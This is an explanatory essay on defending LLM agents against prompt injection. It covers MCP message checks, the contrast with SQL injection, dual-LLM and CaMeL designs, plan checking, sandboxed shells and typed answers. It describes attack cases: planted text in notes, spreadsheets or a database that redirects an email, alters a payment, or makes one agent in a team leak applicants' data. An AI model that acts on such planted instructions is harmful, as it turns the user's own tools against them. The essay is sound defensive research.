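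Rejecting an invalid message is less disruptive when the sender is a model, because the model can try again. The Agentic AI Foundation recommends checking a model's arguments against the schema, returning an error message with the reason for the failure, and letting the model correct the call. This doesn't help when the fault is in an old client or a gateway that alters messages, because neither can fix its own code.

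A ban on repeated names would probably be the easiest improvement for MCP. None of the ten models in Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz's tests was seen to write a repeated name into a call, so the ban should block few legitimate calls. Internet engineers discussed a similar rule in 2014 for a standard on cryptographic keys. Bray (2014), in *JWK member names*, quotes an exchange in which the security reviewer Stephen Kent wanted to require rejection, partly to encourage a move to better parsers. Many JSON libraries still discard the extra copy before the application can see it, so some developers would have to change their parser or its settings.

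MCP's maintainers could ban repeated names only in future versions of the protocol, because every request now includes its protocol version. But a server that also supports older versions would then need two rules for repeated names. Rejecting repeated names in every request would be simpler and seems unlikely to break much.

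## What can a grammar do when the input is natural language?

A strict message format such as CBCL's can specify everything about a message except what its sentences mean. LangSec's first rule is to define the input language, but nobody knows how to write rules for prose that separate sentences that inform the model from sentences that command it, which is the distinction that matters most for security.

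English has a grammatical form for commands, but that form is a poor guide to whether an agent should act on a sentence. An agent must obey the command "Please log in first" on a shop's checkout page to buy anything, but it may pay a thief if it acts on the statement "Our bank details have changed." The right response depends on who wrote the sentence, where it appears and what the user wanted.

Filters that try to draw this line anyway do badly. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 60 tasks that require following at least one helpful instruction from a third party. Without a filter, an agent running on GPT-4o completed 53% of them. It completed none when ProtectAI screened its input and 10% with PIGuard, because both detectors mistook helpful instructions for attacks. A third detector, PromptGuard 2, caused no such drop when there were no attacks, but 27% of attacks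 still succeeded, compared with 38% without a filter.

### Why prompt injection isn't SQL injection

SQL is a language for querying databases. Suppose a library's website lets visitors search for books by author, and a carelessly written program pastes the visitor's text directly into an SQL command. If the text contains a character with a special meaning in SQL, such as a quotation mark, the database may treat that character as the end of the author's name and read the rest of the text as part of the command.

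A parameterised query, also called a prepared statement, prevents this in four steps:

1. The program sends the command with a placeholder where the name will go.
2. The database parses the command into a tree that has an empty place for one value.
3. The program sends the visitor's text separately.
4. The database puts the text in the empty place and runs the command.

The database parses the query before the text arrives, so nothing in the text can change the parse tree. It then compares the text with the names in its table.

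David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that no defence against prompt injection is a direct counterpart to parameterized queries, the remedy for SQL injection. A database handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens before it. Developers who treat prompt injection as a kind of SQL injection will therefore expect a cure that may never be found. Reserved tokens and StruQ's separate inputs give a prompt something like a placeholder, but the model still computes its answer from everything in the prompt, and it has to interpret a document to be useful.

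David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into misusing its authority by someone who has less. Developers can usually repair such a program, but the article calls language models "inherently confusable". It therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker could use any tool the model can use, and to restrict those tools with ordinary software. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. The article also repeats a rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent reading email from strangers would then have no tools that the strangers shouldn't have.

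David C says only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. *Foundations of Language Model Security*, the announcement of a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, treats as an open question whether the weakness is inherent in current language models or comes from particular design choices. The advice holds either way, since designers have to work with the models that exist.

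### Is it undecidable whether a message is harmful?

*CBCL* makes the stronger claim that determining whether an arbitrary natural-language message will cause harmful behaviour "requires solving undecidable problems", but this is wrong for a model on its own.

A particular model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length, and its server can limit the length of the reply, so the number of possible prompts and replies is finite. A program can find out what a prompt leads to by running the model on it, and the run always finishes. If the model picks its tokens at random, the program could in principle calculate the probability of every possible reply. If someone also supplied a list of harmful replies and a probability that counted as too high, the harmful prompts would form a finite language. Every finite language is regular, which is the simplest class in the Chomsky hierarchy.

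Exhaustive testing is as unhelpful here as it was for file formats. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens. Testing one complete prompt is easy, but a filter usually has to judge a document before anyone knows which requests and other files will accompany it, and trying the document in every possible prompt is infeasible.

The list of harmful replies would be even harder to obtain, because the same reply can be correct or harmful. A reply that pays a supplier $1,000 is correct if the manager approved the payment and harmful if a stranger planted the request. Researchers might reduce the problem of having too many prompts to test, since a proof about a model need not try every one, but more computing can't supply a missing specification of which replies are harmful. According to NeurIPS, the field has no agreed formal definition of security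 for language models comparable to differential privacy, the standard mathematical definition of privacy.

The claim in *CBCL* does hold for agents that write and run their own programs with no limit on time or storage. Predicting whether such an agent will ever do harm includes predicting what arbitrary programs do, and Rice's theorem rules out a general method for that. Designers can still cap the number of steps, which makes the question decidable, though rarely practical to answer. They can also reject every plan they can't show to be safe, including some harmless ones, or run the program and hold back its effects until they have checked them.

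### The dual-LLM pattern

A designer can limit what prose is able to affect instead of trying to parse it. In April 2023, Willison proposed doing this with the dual-LLM pattern, which divides an agent's work between two models. The privileged model gets the user's request and can call tools, but it never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model reads that text and has no tools.

The privileged model refers to the other model's results by name. It might output a command to show the user "$email-summary-1", and ordinary software would then insert the summary. The name works like the placeholder in a parameterised query. An instruction hidden in the email can corrupt the summary, but the model that reads the email can't call any tools.

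The pattern has a flaw, which Willison credits later researchers with finding (*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, 2025). Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so an instruction planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker, although it never read the planted instruction. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) acknowledges a similar limit in related designs, where text planted in a calendar can alter the content of an email that the agent was right to send.

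### CaMeL

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich designed CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning) in 2025 to close this gap. CaMeL keeps the two models and adds a program that tracks where every value came from.

1. The privileged model receives the trusted request and writes a plan in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter built for the purpose parses the plan and runs it. The restricted language leaves out constructs such as arbitrary "while" loops.
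3. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model and specifies the type of answer it must return, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it. A value derived from others inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call. The system can also ask the user to approve a doubtful one.

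LangSec's methods apply to the plan, which is written in a small formal language with an exact grammar. Only the trusted request influences how the privileged model writes the plan. Untrusted prose can affect which of the plan's existing branches the interpreter takes, but it can't add a new one.

Suppose the manager asked an agent of this kind to pay the total in the supplier's spreadsheet.

| Step in the plan | Result | Source on the tag |
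|---|---|---|
| Read the spreadsheet | The text of the sheet | Supplier |
| Have the quarantined model extract the total, as a number | 1,000,000 | Supplier |
| Look up the supplier's account in the firm's records | An account number | Firm |
| Pay the total into the account | A payment, if the policy allows it | Both of the above |

An instruction hidden in the sheet can't add a second payment or redirect this one, because neither the steps nor the account number depends on the sheet. The amount does depend on it, so a policy could require the manager to approve, on a screen showing the number, any amount that came from outside the firm. Without such a policy, the agent would pay the million dollars even if the sheet contained no planted instruction.

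### How well does it work?

The usual test is AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which an agent is given 97 tasks, such as paying a bill, and reads data that contains planted instructions. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, and agents using it completed about as many tasks as agents without it.

Two attacks succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains both. In one, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark counted this as a successful attack because the quotation contained the text it checked for. In the other, the user had asked the agent to make a payment as a document directed, a case excluded from CaMeL's threat model.

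*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) extended AgentDojo to teams of agents and tested five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when every agent used it. These agents had no policies, so the protection came entirely from separating the plan from the data.

Policies mattered far more when *The LLMbda Calculus* reran CaMeL on AgentDojo. With policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against agents using the model MiMo-v2.5. Turning policies on blocked every attack, but the agents completed far fewer tasks. The two studies probably tested quite different attacks. A fixed plan stops an instruction that calls for an extra step, but only a policy can stop one that alters a value in an existing step.

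Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date, which the CaMeL paper lists among the system's main drawbacks. Asking the user instead works only while the user reads the questions. Willison welcomes CaMeL as the first credible defence that doesn't simply add more AI, but worries about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

### Checking the whole plan first

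CaMeL checks each call when the plan reaches it, so an agent may finish nine steps before a policy forbids the tenth. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole plan before it starts. Its software converts the plan into a finite-state machine and labels each state with the tools called so far and the sources of their arguments. A program called a model checker then examines every path through the machine for one that breaks a rule.

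The rules can cover an entire run. A security team could require that an agent never disconnect a computer without the response team's approval, or that it eventually close every incident ticket it opens. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns the offending path, and the privileged model uses it to repair the plan. In effect, this applies to the plan LangSec's rule that input must be fully recognized before it is processed.

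The method has to assume that a loop can stop after any number of rounds, so it may reject a safe plan. It also can't check facts that are known only during the run, such as who may read a particular file. CaMeL's ordinary checks therefore remain in place.

### When one agent's data becomes another's instructions

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent and can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, all using CaMeL, in which one read a database, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. The user asked the team to send a summary of some job applicants to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction to also send the information to an outside address.

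The database agent and the coordinator both handled the planted text as data. The coordinator then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which trusted the whole request because the coordinator was its user. The messaging agent messaged Julie and emailed the applicants' details to the outside address. This is a parser differential in which the sender reads a string as data and the receiver reads it as an instruction.

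The remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends trusted instructions and untrusted values through separate channels, so the receiving agent's privileged model never sees the values. It reduced the benchmark's attack success rate from 0.2% to 0.0%. That difference is too small to justify much trouble, and the constructed attack is a better reason to adopt multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, although the loss was modest for the strongest models.

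### Watching what a command does

Many agents work through a shell, a tool that runs whatever command they type. A command can start any program, so nobody can reliably predict its effects, as the undecidability results would suggest. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a shell that instead runs each command in a sandbox, records which files and websites the command reads, and holds back its changes to files until a policy has checked them. Network requests have to be checked before they are sent, because nobody can take back information that another server has received.

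Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe.

| Tasks | Approval requests per completed task | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 office tasks | 5.8 times fewer | 7.9 percentage points lower |
| Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks | 22.5 times fewer | 9.7 percentage points lower |

The first row is based on very few tasks. Still, users should pay more attention to each request when there are fewer of them. Kim and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. In a separate test with no approvals, none of their attacks succeeded against Flowsh, even when they assumed that the attacker controlled everything the model wrote after reading the planted text.

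### How much can a typed answer carry?

In the original dual-LLM pattern, the privileged model receives no information about the content of untrusted text. This makes some ordinary tasks impossible. For example, an assistant can't arrange a meeting if it can't access the other person's availability.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets the quarantined model answer the privileged model only with whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) ranks types by how much information they can carry. An answer with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits.

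| Type of answer | Possible values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of five labels | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| A date in a given year | 365 | 8.5 bits |
| 100 tokens of text, from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰ | About 1,661 bits |

Even an attacker who fully controls the quarantined model can only choose among the five labels, and can't use them to write an instruction that the privileged model might follow. The set of allowed labels is a small grammar, and constrained decoding can enforce it.

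Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, adds the type of each value to its tag. A policy can then let a yes-or-no answer from a stranger's email influence an important action but block free text from doing so. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. It also completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under policy enforcement when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. Without policies, every design Costa and colleagues tested was vulnerable, including FIDES.

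Jacob and colleagues tested typed answers on three agents. In the table, each pair of figures gives the result without and with the defence.

| Agent | What it learns from untrusted text | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each review | 21.8%, 22.4% | 31.7%, 0% |
| Arranging meetings | A list of time slots | 90.0%, 91.0% | 63.0%, 0% |
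| Fixing software bugs | The kind of bug, and the files and lines that look relevant | 68.3%, 45.0% | 98.9%, 0% |

Some types are broad. A whole number with no upper limit can encode a text of any length, so a designer should set a range. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists for a similar reason. An email address has a strict format, but an attacker's address fits it too, which is how Bob's document went to the wrong address. Small answers also add up, since an agent that asks a thousand yes-or-no questions about a document can receive a thousand bits from it.

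A more basic problem is that bits measure how much an attacker can choose, which may have little to do with how much harm the choice does. "Is this invoice genuine?" has a one-bit answer, but a wrong answer could cost the firm a million dollars. A planted instruction or an untrue document can make the quarantined model give a false answer of the correct type. Jacob and colleagues treat this kind of deception as out of scope, but careful design can reduce it. Their shopping agent uses the median score of a product's reviews, so a single hostile review has little effect, though a seller with many fake reviews could still mislead it.

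### Which tasks lose the most?

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if a single sequence of tool calls and a final response can complete it whatever the data contain. Examples include sending a colleague the three latest emails, or sending a summary of them if the quarantined model writes the summary and the privileged model passes it on unread. These tasks lose little under CaMeL or FIDES. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is data-dependent, because the agent doesn't know which tools it will need until it has read the list.

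Typed answers make a data-dependent task workable if the agent needs only a few simple facts, such as the free slots in someone's week. They help less when the agent needs an explanation. The bug-fixing agent succeeded about a third less often, probably because a list of line numbers leaves out the explanation of what is going wrong that a report's prose often gives.

Defences that plan the agent's actions in advance do worst on tasks that force it to change the plan halfway. Every task in *AgentDyn* requires such a change. For example, a website may email a login code that the agent has to fetch before it can continue. CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of four models, though no attacks succeeded. DRIFT, which also starts from a plan but can approve later changes to it, completed 30% of the tasks with GPT-4o and let through fewer than 1% of attacks.

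CaMeL scored zero partly because of how Li and colleagues designed the test. They included only tasks that a fixed plan can't handle, and they told agents not to ask the user for confirmation, though asking might have let the user approve a new plan. AgentDojo has the opposite problem, since only 6 of its 97 tasks require replanning. The work people give to agents probably falls between the two.

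It is still unclear whether a secure agent has to be less useful, and NeurIPS lists this among the field's open questions. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that the RANDORI system achieved near-perfect security in its tests while completing as many tasks as an undefended agent, so the loss of usefulness under CaMeL may be partly due to CaMeL's particular design.

These defences fail almost by definition when the user asks the agent to follow instructions in a file. One AgentDojo task asks it to read a file and do exactly what it says. When *The LLMbda Calculus* reran this task, CaMeL's privileged model couldn't see the file, so it wrote a plan that went through the instructions one by one and called whichever tool each required. The plan acted as an interpreter and the file as its program, which is how LangSec describes software and its inputs in general. With policies off, whoever wrote the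 file could control the agent's tools.

*The LLMbda Calculus* finds that four independently designed systems failed on much the same few cases, and concludes that these cases show a limit of tracking where data comes from. Tags can record that an instruction came from a file, but this doesn't settle whether the agent should follow it when the user has asked the agent to obey the file. A designer can restrict which tools such a file may trigger, or have someone read it first.
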